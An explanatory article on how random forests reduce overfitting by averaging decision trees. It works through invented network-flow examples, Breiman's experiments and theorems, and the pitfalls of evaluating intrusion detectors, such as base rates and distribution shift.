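# Random forests: how averaging decision trees reduces overfitting, and how forests fail on shifted and adversarial network traffic

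## Decision trees, overfitting and network traffic records

A random forest is a machine-learning classifier in which many decision trees, each trained on its own random resample of the training data, vote on the class of an input. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the method its name and its usual form in 2001. It suits tabular data, with a row per case and a column per measured feature. Routers and monitoring tools produce enormous amounts of such data by summarizing each network connection as a row of numbers, and researchers train forests to identify the rows that belong to attacks. These forests often come close to perfect scores in laboratory tests, but they can do much worse on traffic that differs from their training data. Both the strengths and the weaknesses stem from how individual trees work.

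### Growing a tree

A decision tree sends an input through yes/no tests on single features, such as "duration under 2 seconds", until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. The cut-off value in a test, here 2 seconds, is its threshold. The training algorithm starts with all the training records in one group (a node), picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the records by that test, and repeats the process on each part.

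Gini impurity is a common measure for choosing the best test at a node. It is the sum over the classes of p(1 − p), where p is the share of the node's records that belong to the class. It is 0 when all the records belong to one class and, with two classes, 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The best test is the one that reduces impurity the most. The reduction is the node's impurity minus the impurities of its two parts, each weighted by the share of records it receives.

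Take ten invented flow records, each summarising one connection. Four come from an attacker guessing passwords.

| Flow | Duration (s) | Packets | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 12 | attack |
| 2 | 0.7 | 14 | attack |
| 3 | 1.1 | 11 | attack |
| 4 | 1.6 | 13 | attack |
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 | benign |
| 6 | 3.2 | 40 | benign |
| 7 | 5.0 | 12 | benign |
| 8 | 8.0 | 90 | benign |
| 9 | 14.0 | 25 | benign |
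| 10 | 30.0 | 200 | benign |

Before any test, the impurity is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The test "duration under 2 seconds" separates flows 1 to 5 from flows 6 to 10. The short flows are four attacks and one benign, with impurity 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the long flows are all benign, with impurity 0. Each group holds half the records, so the weighted impurity after the test is 0.16, a drop of 0.32. The test "packets under 20" separates four attacks and two benign flows (impurity 0.44) from four benign flows (impurity 0), which leaves a weighted impurity of 0.27, a drop of 0.21. No other test on either column beats the duration test, so it becomes the first test of the tree.

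Any threshold between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds would divide these ten records in the same way, but the choice affects which side of the split a future flow of 2.5 seconds falls on. The training data do not determine the threshold within this range, so the software has to choose one.

Choosing the test that removes the most mistakes works badly, as *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a doctoral thesis, shows with another table of ten records. Two records belong to one class and eight to the other, and all three available tests leave the larger class in the majority on both sides, so none of them reduces the number of mistakes. Yet one test puts five records of the larger class in a group that needs no further splitting. Gini impurity reflects this progress, falling from 0.32 to 0.24 with that test while barely changing with the weakest one. The procedure is still greedy, because it takes the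 best test at each step without looking further ahead. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data best is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact search.

### Overfitting, bias and variance

After the duration test, flow 5 is still grouped with four attacks. An algorithm that continues until every leaf is pure will add a second test, "packets under 10", and give flow 5 a leaf of its own. The tree now classifies all ten records correctly, but its new rule, that short flows with few packets are benign, rests on a single record. If someone labelled flow 5 wrongly, the tree will classify short attacks with few packets as benign. Labelling errors are plausible here; *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) points out that reliable labels for network attacks are typically unavailable and that researchers often resort to heuristics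 instead.

This does not show up in the training error. *Understanding Random Forests* proves that splitting a leaf never raises the training error, however the split is chosen. A leaf predicts the majority class of its records. After a split, each part either keeps that prediction, which leaves its errors unchanged, or switches to its own majority class, which can only reduce them. Splitting until every leaf holds a single record brings the training error to zero, even if the labels were random, unless two records with identical features have different labels.

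A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample so closely that it does worse on new data from the same source than a simpler model would. The thesis illustrates this with 100 random pairs of training and test sets from a known distribution. As the model grows more complex, the average training error keeps falling towards zero, while the average test error falls at first and then rises.

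One remedy for overfitting is to stop growing the tree early, by capping its depth or refusing to split small nodes. This can miss a good split that would have followed a poor one, so for single trees it usually works better to grow the whole tree and then prune the branches that do not help on held-out data. Random forests mostly leave their trees unpruned and rely on averaging.

Bias and variance help explain why averaging should help. Suppose a hundred trees are each grown on a separate training set, drawn from the same network under the same conditions, and each tree estimates the probability that a particular new flow is an attack. Bias is the gap between the average of the hundred estimates and the true probability. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

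Suppose nine in ten flows with exactly these features are attacks, so the true probability is 0.9. Fully grown trees have pure leaves, so each can only predict 0 or 1. If 85 of 100 such trees predict 1 and 15 predict 0, their average is 0.85, which gives a squared bias of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Trees with a single test might all predict about 0.6, for a squared bias of 0.09 and almost no variance. Under squared error, the expected error on a new case is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise that no model can remove. Excluding noise, the fully grown trees do worse here than the single-test trees, 0.13 against 0.09, and nearly all of their error is variance.

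### Flow records and intrusion detection

The rows in the example are simplified flow records. *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting such records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol, which together identify one direction of a conversation between two programs. A flow record contains measured properties, such as the total number of bytes, and usually some identifying ones, such as the source address. It does not include the contents of the packets.

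A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches traffic and flags what looks malicious. The glossary entry for *network-based intrusion detection and prevention system* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers products that stop the activity. Older systems search packets for the signatures of known attacks, which requires readable contents. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and Ait Yahia (2026) explain that encryption has made contents harder to read and flow records more important. They add that many learning-based detectors classify each record without regard to the flows before and after it. A forest in such a detector takes one record, collects its trees' votes, and raises an alarm if the winning class is an attack.

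Tree ensembles, which include forests and gradient boosting (trees grown one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it), became popular for this work for practical reasons. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) lists their resistance to irrelevant features, their ability to mix different types of input, and their feature importance scores. Flow features are also badly skewed, with most connections carrying a few kilobytes and a few carrying gigabytes. This skew doesn't affect how a tree divides the records, since replacing byte counts with their logarithms only changes the thresholds. Each path down a tree is also a conjunction of conditions, and *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026), a study of traffic on a network that hides its users' identities, argues that the traffic it looked for takes this form, for instance a long duration together with a small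 average packet size.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), tree ensembles beat the best of three neural networks on all four datasets, but only by 0.5 to 1.2 points of F1 (an accuracy measure explained below). The paper limits this finding to the models and settings it tested. In *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics*, Al-Dahmani, Bin Safwan and colleagues (2026) compared a forest with TabPFN-2.5, a neural network pretrained for tables in general, on 3.6 million records from household and industrial devices. The forest was more accurate at separating attacks from normal records (99.48% against 97.2%), but it took 0.82 seconds to process 10,000 records, while TabPFN-2.5 took 0.02. The comparison is not quite even, because TabPFN-2.5 works best on fewer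 than 10,000 records and was given only subsamples of the larger tables. Outside security, *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tables, found that recent neural networks perform as well as gradient-boosted trees or better. The popularity of trees in intrusion detection is therefore weak evidence that they are the best choice for it.

### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the share of all flows classified correctly, is the most familiar measure but one of the least useful in this field. The alternatives are calculated from four counts: true positives (TP, attacks flagged), false negatives (FN, attacks missed), false positives (FP, benign flows flagged) and true negatives (TN, benign flows passed). *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluations in industrial intrusion detection, sets out the usual rates.

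- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector catches.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows wrongly flagged as attacks.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is pulled toward the lower of the two, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.64, while their ordinary average is 0.7.

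When a detector has to name the type of attack, each class has its own F1, and macro-F1 is their plain average. If a detector has an F1 of 1 on nine classes and 0 on a tenth, its macro-F1 is 0.9, however rare the failed class is. Accuracy and overall F1 can hide such a failure. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a forest scored 99.98% on both, but its F1 was 0.0% on ARP spoofing, an attack that redirects traffic inside a local network. Al-Dahmani and colleagues found a milder case, in which their forest named the attack type with 99.44% accuracy but had an F1 of 69.8% for scanning, which made up 0.8% of the attack records. However, a class with a handful of test records affects macro-F1 as much as one with a million, and Arp and colleagues warn that macro-F1 overstates small classes.

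A detector is calibrated if, among the flows to which it gives a 90% probability of being an attack, about 90% are attacks. Analysts who work through alarms in order of score depend on calibration. A single fully grown tree is nearly always badly calibrated, because its leaves are pure and it therefore gives every flow a probability of 0% or 100%.

A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are, as well as on its recall and false positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the example of a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving a trace in ten records, so 20 records are intrusive and 999,980 are not. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision would be 20 / 1,020,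 or roughly 2%, although its accuracy would be 99.9%. A detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.998%. With perfect recall, raising precision to two thirds requires a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a detector with a more realistic recall of 70% would have a precision of 58%.

The mix of traffic in a benchmark can hide this problem. Attacks make up 14.4% of the device records that Al-Dahmani and colleagues used. On those records, the same detector, with perfect recall and 1 false positive per 1,000 benign records, would have a precision above 99%.

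Detectors have been slow to reach the false positive rates that Axelsson called for. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most learning-based detectors still had rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Some recent results are better. The forest in *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* would produce about 60 false alerts an hour on a network with a million flows an hour, or 6 in 100,000. The paper describes this as a reasonable workload, but if an hour contained 20 attack flows and the forest detected them all, three in four alerts would still be false.

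### When traffic departs from the training data

All these measures describe the traffic they were computed on. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and for a NIDS it can arise in three ways. Traffic changes over time as users adopt new applications and attackers adopt new tools. Networks also differ from one another. A hospital and a university run different machines, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other. Finally, an attacker can deliberately alter malicious traffic until a trained classifier mislabels it, which is called evasion.

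A test that draws its training and test records at random from one collection, as the 80/20 split of Al-Dahmani and colleagues does, will not detect any of the three. Arp and colleagues found similar problems in 30 papers from the leading security conferences. In 90% of the papers, at least some of the data did not properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the models had learned from information that would not be available in practice, such as future traffic, and more than half of the papers did not adequately consider what an attacker might do to the model itself.

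## How a random forest is built

A project usually has only one training set from its network, so it can't grow each tree on a separate one. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) drew many new samples from the single training set, grew a tree on each and let the trees vote. He called this bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". A random forest also adds randomness inside each tree.

### The algorithm

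Suppose the training set has N records with M features each. The method in Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, runs as follows.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample: pick N records at random from the training set, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Start a tree with the whole sample in one node, and pick m of the M features at random.
3. Among those m features only, find the test that reduces impurity the most, and split the node by it.
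4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each new node, with a fresh random choice of m features every time, until every leaf is pure. Do not prune.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are B trees.
6. To classify a new record, send it down all B trees. Each tree casts one vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

The algorithm draws a new random set of m features at each node, so a feature left out at the top of a tree can still be considered further down. If m equals M, there is no restriction and the result is bagging. If m is 1, the algorithm picks the feature at random and optimizes only the threshold. Restricting the features makes the trees less alike, which makes averaging them more effective.

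Breiman tried setting m to 1 and to log₂M + 1, rounded down. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses the square root of M by default for classification (*Ensembles*). For a table with 100 features, Breiman's formula gives 7 and scikit-learn's gives 10. The exact choice often matters little. In Breiman's tests, the error rates for his two values differed by less than one percentage point on average, although the gap was wider on his three largest datasets.

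Small values of m also save time, because the search at each node covers fewer features. Breiman took four minutes on a 250 MHz Macintosh to grow 100 trees with m = 1 on images of handwritten zip codes, which have 256 features. AdaBoost, a boosting method that searches all the features at each node, took almost three hours.

In step 6, scikit-learn departs from Breiman's method by averaging the trees' class probabilities instead of counting their votes. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, points out that this makes no difference with fully grown trees, because the average of their 0s and 1s is the share of votes. The two rules can disagree when the trees stop early and their leaves are mixed. If three trees put the probability of an attack at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the vote is two to one for benign, but the average is 0.57 and the forest raises an alarm.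 Such cases seem to be rare or to cancel out. Breiman compared the two rules on every classification dataset in his bagging paper and found virtually identical error rates.

Averaging many trees also estimates class probabilities more accurately than using a single tree. Breiman tested this on simulated data with known class probabilities. A single tree's estimates were off by 0.189 on average, and the averaged estimates of 25 bagged trees were off by 0.124.

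### The records each tree leaves out

Because step 1 puts each record back after drawing it, a bootstrap sample contains some records several times and others not at all. A single draw misses a particular record with probability 1 − 1/N. The N draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. That is 0.335 for 6 records, 0.349 for 10 and 0.368 for 1,000. As N grows, the probability approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, because N times the logarithm of 1 − 1/N approaches −1. Each tree therefore misses about 37% of the training records and uses the other 63%.

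Each sample misses more than a third of the data. Breiman tried samples of 2N records after a reader of his draft suggested larger ones. These miss only about 14% of the data, but accuracy did not improve.

The records left out of a tree's bootstrap sample can be used to test that tree. For each training record, the algorithm counts votes only from the trees whose samples left it out, then compares the winning class with the record's label. The share of records for which this vote is wrong is the out-of-bag error. Calculating it takes little extra computation because the trees already exist. Breiman cites his earlier study of bagged classifiers, in which this estimate was as accurate as one from a separate test set the size of the training set, and concludes that no separate test set is necessary. That conclusion holds only for new data like the training data, because every out-of-bag record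 comes from the same collection as the records used to build the trees.

The out-of-bag error overestimates the forest's error until the forest is large enough for about a third of its trees to predict as well as all of them. In a forest of 100 trees, only about 37 vote on each record's out-of-bag prediction, and a smaller forest usually makes more errors.

Breiman used the same records to measure how much a forest relies on each feature. He shuffled one feature's values among a tree's out-of-bag records, ran them down the tree again, and recorded how far the forest's error rose. This measure is harder to interpret when features carry the same information. In a diabetes dataset, a forest that used only the top-ranked feature had an error of 29.7%. Adding the second-ranked feature lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the third-ranked feature instead lowered it to 26.4%. Many features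 in flow records overlap in this way, such as packet counts and byte counts.

scikit-learn offers a different score that adds up the impurity reductions from each feature's tests. Its documentation warns that this score favours features with many distinct values. In a flow record, that would favour a byte count over a protocol number.

### A forest of five trees

Six of the invented flows from the earlier example are enough to run the whole algorithm by hand.

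| Flow | Duration (s) | Packets | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 14 | attack |
| 3 | 1.1 | 11 | attack |
| 4 | 1.6 | 13 | attack |
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 | benign |
| 6 | 3.2 | 40 | benign |
| 7 | 5.0 | 12 | benign |

Here there are six training examples (N = 6) and two features, duration and packets (M = 2). We consider one feature at each node (m = 1), chosen at random, and place each threshold halfway between the two neighbouring values in the sample.

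Suppose the draws for tree 1 are flows 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 6, which leaves flows 4 and 7 out of bag. The sample has three attack rows and three benign rows, so its impurity is 0.5. The randomly chosen feature for the first node is duration, which has three possible thresholds. A threshold of 0.8 seconds would reduce the weighted impurity to 0.40, 1.0 would leave it at 0.50, and 2.15 would reduce it to 0.25, so the node splits at 2.15. Both copies of flow 6 last longer than that and form a benign leaf. The shorter flows are flow 2, flow 3 twice and flow 5. The randomly chosen feature for their node is packets, and a threshold of 8.5 separates flow 5 from the attacks. Every leaf is now pure, so tree 1 is complete.

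The algorithm builds the other four trees in the same way. The last column shows each tree's vote on a new flow that lasts 1.2 seconds and has 10 packets.

| Tree | Flows in the sample | Out of bag | The tree predicts an attack if | Vote on the new flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 4, 7 | duration is under 2.15 and packets are over 8.5 | attack |
| 2 | 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 3, 6 | packets are over 12.5 | benign |
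| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | duration is under 2.4 | attack |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 6 | packets are over 8.5 and duration is under 3.3 | attack |
| 5 | 2, 2, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 3, 4 | duration is under 0.8 | benign |

The forest classifies the new flow as an attack by three votes to two. Tree 2 is a poor classifier because its sample happened to leave out flow 6, the only benign flow with many packets, so its only test would flag any large download. The forest still classifies flow 6 correctly because trees 1, 3 and 5 outvote trees 2 and 4.

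Flow 3, an attack that lasted 1.1 seconds and contained 11 packets, shows how an out-of-bag prediction works. Only trees 2 and 5 grew without it, so only their votes count. Both vote benign, which makes the out-of-bag prediction wrong. The full forest classifies flow 3 correctly by three votes to two, but all three correct votes come from trees that had flow 3 in their samples.

The same gap appears across the whole table. The full forest classifies all six training flows correctly, which would suggest zero error. The out-of-bag votes are right for flows 2 and 7, wrong for flows 3, 5 and 6, and tied for flow 4. An estimate based on one or two votes per record is too noisy to use. Each flow also has about a 13% chance of landing in all five samples, which would leave no tree to test it. The scikit-learn documentation warns of this problem in small forests, but with 100 trees the chance is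 negligible.

### Where the parts came from

Random forests take their bootstrap samples and voting from Breiman's 1996 paper. Unlike in random forests, each tree in that paper could use all the features at every node, and Breiman pruned the trees.

The random choice of features has a separate origin in Tin Kam Ho's work on handwritten digits at Bell Laboratories in the mid-1990s. In *Random Decision Forests*, Ho grew each tree on all the training images but gave it only a random 100 or 200 of the available features, such as the values of single pixels. Every tree still classified the training images perfectly, but the trees made different mistakes on new ones. Accuracy rose almost steadily as Ho added trees.

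Ho's 1998 paper extended the method to ordinary tables, usually with half the features per tree, and compared it with bagging and boosting on fourteen datasets. The method did best on tables with many features and many records, and had no advantage on small tables with few features. In some of the experiments, Ho drew a new subset at every split, as a random forest does, but did not use bootstrap samples.

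In *Shape Quantization and Recognition with Randomized Trees* (1997), Yali Amit and Donald Geman described images by the spatial arrangement of small local patterns. The number of possible arrangements was practically unlimited, so they searched only a small random sample at each node. They then averaged the class probabilities from the trees' leaves, as scikit-learn does now. Breiman credits their paper as the start of his own ideas.

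His 2001 paper combined bagging with the random choice at each node. Its formal definition of a random forest is much wider, covering any collection of voting trees whose randomness comes from independent draws from one distribution, so it includes plain bagging and Ho's method. Later authors mostly use the name only for the combination. For instance, *Extremely randomized trees* (Geurts, Ernst and Wehenkel, 2006) lists bagging, random subspaces and random forests as three separate methods.

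### Extremely randomised trees and gradient boosting

Geurts and colleagues added more randomness. Their trees also pick some features at random at each node, but they draw one threshold for each feature at random between its lowest and highest values in that node, instead of searching for the best threshold. The best of these random tests then splits the node. Each tree uses the whole training set instead of a bootstrap sample.

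The random thresholds are meant to reduce variance further, and using the full training set is meant to limit the added bias. On 12 classification datasets, with 100 trees per method, extremely randomised trees were significantly more accurate than random forests on five and never significantly worse. The test setup favoured random forests, because Geurts and colleagues gave them the best value of m for each dataset and used the default for their own method.

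Each tree in a random forest learns the whole task independently of the others, so several processors can grow the trees at the same time. Gradient boosting grows its trees in order because each one learns to predict only the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees are usually shallow, and the model adds up their outputs instead of taking a vote.

Boosting would start by giving each of the six flows above the same probability of being an attack, 0.5. The error is then +0.5 for each attack and −0.5 for each benign flow. A tree with a single test would split on duration at 2.4 seconds, which raises the estimate for the four short flows and lowers it for the two long ones. This improves five of the six estimates but worsens the one for flow 5, which is short but benign. Flow 5 now has the largest error, so it has more influence on the next tree.

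The learning rate shrinks each tree's contribution. The scikit-learn documentation cites advice to keep it at 0.1 or below and to allow enough trees for training to stop when the model no longer improves on held-out data.

Boosting concentrates on the remaining errors, which is a risk when labels are wrong, as they often are for network attacks. Breiman tested this by changing one in twenty training labels at random in nine small datasets and comparing a forest with AdaBoost, a boosting method that gives more weight to the records that earlier trees misclassified. AdaBoost's error rate rose by 43% on breast cancer records and by 49% on records of votes in the US Congress, while the forest's rose by 2% and 6%. But on a set of 336 E. coli records, both error rates rose by about 8%. Current gradient boosting is probably less fragile than AdaBoost, because its usual loss function, the log-loss,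 tolerates mislabelled records better.

### Breiman's test results

Breiman's main comparison reports error rates for forests, single trees and AdaBoost on 19 datasets. Twelve of them are small, with between 208 and 2,310 records. For each of these, he set aside a random 10% of the records and grew two forests of 100 trees on the rest, one for each of his two values of m. He chose the forest with the lower out-of-bag error and measured its error on the 10%. He repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Of the other seven datasets, three were larger and had fixed test sets, and four were artificial.

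The forests had a lower error than AdaBoost on 12 of the 19 datasets and a higher one on 7, often by small margins. Their advantage over single trees was much larger. On 208 sonar records, the error was 31.7% for one tree and 15.9% for the forest. The error fell from 30.4% to 3.4% on 990 vowel sounds, and from 19.8% to 3.5% on 5,000 test images of distorted capital letters.

These figures understate how accurate a single tree can be, because they come from trees grown to be part of a forest. Breiman's "One tree" column gives the average error of the forest's own trees, each tested on its out-of-bag records. These trees are each grown without about 37% of the training records, choose among a few random features at each node, and are not pruned. Breiman's 1996 paper gives a fairer comparison for some of the same datasets, because it uses carefully pruned single trees. The table shows error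 rates in percent.

| Dataset | Average tree in the forest (2001) | Single pruned tree (1996) | 50 bagged trees (1996) | Random forest (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 19.8 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 17.2 | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Glass | 36.9 | 30.4 | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| Diabetes | 33.1 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 |

The letters and satellite figures are the easiest to compare because both papers used training and test sets of the same sizes. For glass and diabetes, the papers used different random hold-outs, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

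On the letters, the forest still makes fewer than a third as many errors as the pruned tree, and about half as many as bagging. On the diabetes data, the forest's advantage over a single tree shrinks from 8.9 percentage points to 1.1, and its error is no lower than bagging's. Breiman suspected that bagging was already close to the lowest possible error on this dataset. In an earlier comparison of 22 classifiers, the best had an error of 22.3%.

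## Why averaging trees reduces variance, and where the reduction stops

Breiman's forests made far fewer errors than their individual trees did on average, and the usual explanation is that averaging reduces variance. A short calculation shows how much variance averaging can remove and what limits the reduction.

### The variance of an average

Each of the B trees in a forest predicts a number for the same new flow. These predictions would vary if we repeatedly drew a fresh training set from the same network and grew a new forest on it. Over these repetitions, let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction and ρ the correlation between the predictions of two trees in the same forest. The correlation is 0 if one tree's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the trees always err together. Trees in a forest have a positive ρ because they grow from the same training set, so an unrepresentative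 set skews all their predictions.

The variance of the forest's average takes four steps.

1. Dividing a quantity by B divides its variance by B². The variance of the average is therefore the variance of the sum of the predictions, divided by B².
2. The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances of all B² ordered pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. The B pairs of a tree with itself contribute σ² each. The other B(B − 1) pairs contribute ρσ² each.
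3. The variance of the average is therefore [Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] / B², which equals σ²/B + ρσ² − ρσ²/B.
4. Collecting the terms that contain B gives **ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B**.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the forest grows, leaving the first term, which does not contain B, as the variance floor.

Suppose the trees predict a number of seconds, with σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.3. The middle column of the table gives the variance of their average. The right-hand column gives the same variance for a second forest, whose trees are individually worse (σ² = 5) but half as correlated (ρ = 0.15).

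| Trees | σ² = 4, ρ = 0.3 | σ² = 5, ρ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.175 |
| 100 | 1.228 | 0.793 |
| No limit | 1.2 | 0.75 |

In the first forest, ten trees achieve 90% of the possible reduction in variance, and the next ninety add little. The second forest starts with higher variance than the first, but has lower variance from four trees onwards.

This is why a random forest restricts the features at each split. In the ten invented flows used earlier, duration gave the best first test. If every tree can use duration at its first node, most trees will start with it and resemble one another. With m = 10 out of 100 features, only one tree in ten can consider duration there. The others start with a less effective test, which makes them individually worse but less alike. A forest also needs more trees to get close to its floor when the trees are less correlated. At 100 trees,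 the first forest is 2.3% above its floor and the second is 5.7% above.

Averaging does not change bias, because the average of many predictions has the same expected value as each of them. In the earlier example of a flow with a 0.9 probability of being an attack, the error of fully grown trees was 0.13, nearly all of it variance. Averaging a hundred such trees with ρ = 0.3 would lower it to about 0.042. The single-test trees' error of 0.09 was nearly all bias, so averaging would not reduce it. Forests therefore use deep trees, whose error is mainly variance, which averaging can reduce.

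### Breiman's two theorems

Breiman stated his results for forests that vote. Keep the training set fixed, and for a given record let p(j) be the chance that a newly grown tree votes for class j. As the forest grows, the share of votes for class j approaches p(j), just as the share of heads approaches one half in a long run of coin tosses. The forest's answer settles on the class with the largest p(j), and its error rate settles as well. If Y is the record's true class, the error rate approaches

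P[ p(Y) − max p(j) < 0 ], with the maximum over the wrong classes j ≠ Y.

The first theorem shows that the error approaches a limit as the forest grows, so adding trees can't make it climb forever. The theorem doesn't determine how high that limit is, and a forest whose trees all fit the same noise can still overfit.

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the vote share of the right class minus that of the most popular wrong class. The average margin over new records is the strength, s. The second theorem holds when s is positive:

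error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s².

The ρ in this formula is closely related to the earlier one. A tree scores +1 on a record if it votes for the right class, −1 if it votes for the most popular wrong class, and 0 otherwise. Breiman's ρ is the average correlation between the scores of two trees across records, with the training set held fixed. It is low when the trees fail on different records.

The proof has three steps.

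1. The forest errs only when the margin is below 0, which is at least s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any quantity can stray that far, and it gives error ≤ (variance of the margin) / s².
2. The margin is the average score of an unlimited number of trees. As in the earlier formula, only the floor is left, so the variance of the margin is at most ρ times the average variance of a single tree's score.
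3. A score is +1, 0 or −1, so its square is at most 1 and its variance is on average at most 1 − s².

With two classes, trees that are right 80% of the time have a strength of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If ρ is 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.64 / 0.36, or 36%. Halving ρ would lower the bound to 18%, and raising the trees' accuracy to 85% instead would lower it to 21%.

### The bound against measured errors

Breiman reported strength, correlation and error together in a simulation with many weak features. It had ten classes, 1,000 yes/no features, 1,000 training records and 4,000 test records. Each class made some features more likely to be "yes", but these sets overlapped, so no small group of features could identify a class. Since he had generated the data, Breiman could calculate the lowest possible error, 1.0%. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent (as they were in this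 simulation), had an error of 6.2%.

The table gives his measurements for three values of m, with the bound worked out from his strengths and correlations.

| m | Average tree's error | Strength | Correlation | Bound | Forest's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 251% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 88% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 76% | 2.8% |

For m = 10, the bound is about thirty times the measured error. For m = 1, it is above 100%, so any classifier satisfies it. Breiman called the bound "likely to be loose".

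The bound is loose partly because the third step of the proof allows for every vote going to either the right class or its strongest rival. With ten classes, many votes go to other classes and score 0. For m = 10, the trees are right 35% of the time and the strength is 0.22, so only about 13% of votes go to the strongest rival and about half of all scores are 0. Accounting for this lowers the bound from 88% to about 40%. Most of the remaining gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution and also counts margins far above the average.

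The bound is still useful for comparing designs, though it is useless here for predicting the error. As m rises, the bound, the ratio ρ/s² and the measured errors all fall. Breiman used the ratio as a guide. After the run with m = 1, he concluded that he needed stronger trees that stayed nearly uncorrelated, so he raised m to 10 and then to 25.

The experiment also shows that some forests need far more than 100 trees. With m = 10 the error took 2,000 trees to settle, and with m = 1 it had not settled when Breiman stopped at 2,500. With m = 1 the right class leads its strongest rival by only 0.069 of the vote on average. In a forest of 100 trees, chance alone would shift that lead by about 0.06, so the wrong class would often win. With 2,500 trees, the shift would be about 0.01.

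### How many features to consider at each split

Breiman tested how m affects strength and correlation on the sonar data, which have 208 records and 60 features. He held out a random 10% of the records, grew a forest of 100 trees for every m from 1 to 50, and repeated this 80 times. Strength levelled off at about m = 4, but correlation between the trees kept rising. Error fell slightly until m was between 4 and 8, then gradually rose.

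On a breast cancer dataset, where each candidate was a random combination of three features, strength hardly changed with the number of candidates per node, and a single candidate gave the lowest error. On the satellite images, with 4,435 training records, strength and correlation both rose slowly as Breiman increased the number of candidates to 25, and the error fell slightly. He conjectured that strength keeps rising for longer in larger and more complex datasets. On the zip codes, m = 25 reduced the error to 5.8%, from 6.3% with the smaller values he had tried first.

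Categorical features also needed a larger m. In Breiman's program, a test on such a feature used a random subset of its categories, and the trees were too weak when m was low, so he had to use two to three times his usual log₂M + 1. On a DNA dataset with 60 four-valued features, m = 20 gave an error of 3.6%, against 4.2% for AdaBoost.

Intrusion datasets often have millions of records, and their columns include categories such as the protocol. The satellite, zip-code and DNA results are therefore probably a better guide for intrusion data than the sonar results, and values of m above the default are worth trying. Comparing these values by out-of-bag error takes little computation.

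### What the floor consists of

The variance formula treats ρ as given. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, looked into where it comes from. The analysis holds the features of the training records fixed and lets only their labels and the forest's random choices vary. For a forest of B trees and any point x, the variance of the prediction is then exactly

σ²/B + C(B − 1)/B,

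where C is the covariance between the predictions of two trees at x. Replacing C with ρσ² gives the earlier formula. Most earlier theory describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, but this identity holds for a training set of any size. In a simulation with 400 records, the total variance settled within 1.3% of a separate estimate of C as O'Connell added trees.

O'Connell traces C to two causes. The first is that trees reuse the same records. A tree predicts by averaging the labels of the training records in the same leaf as x. A record has a 63% chance of being in a given tree's bootstrap sample, and so a 40% chance of being in both samples for a given pair of trees. If it also shares a leaf with x in both trees, an error in its label affects both predictions. In the five-tree forest built by hand earlier, flow 5 was in four of the five samples, so four trees would have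 trained on a wrong label for it. O'Connell proves that the floor is above zero if at least one record with an uncertain label has some chance of sharing a leaf with x.

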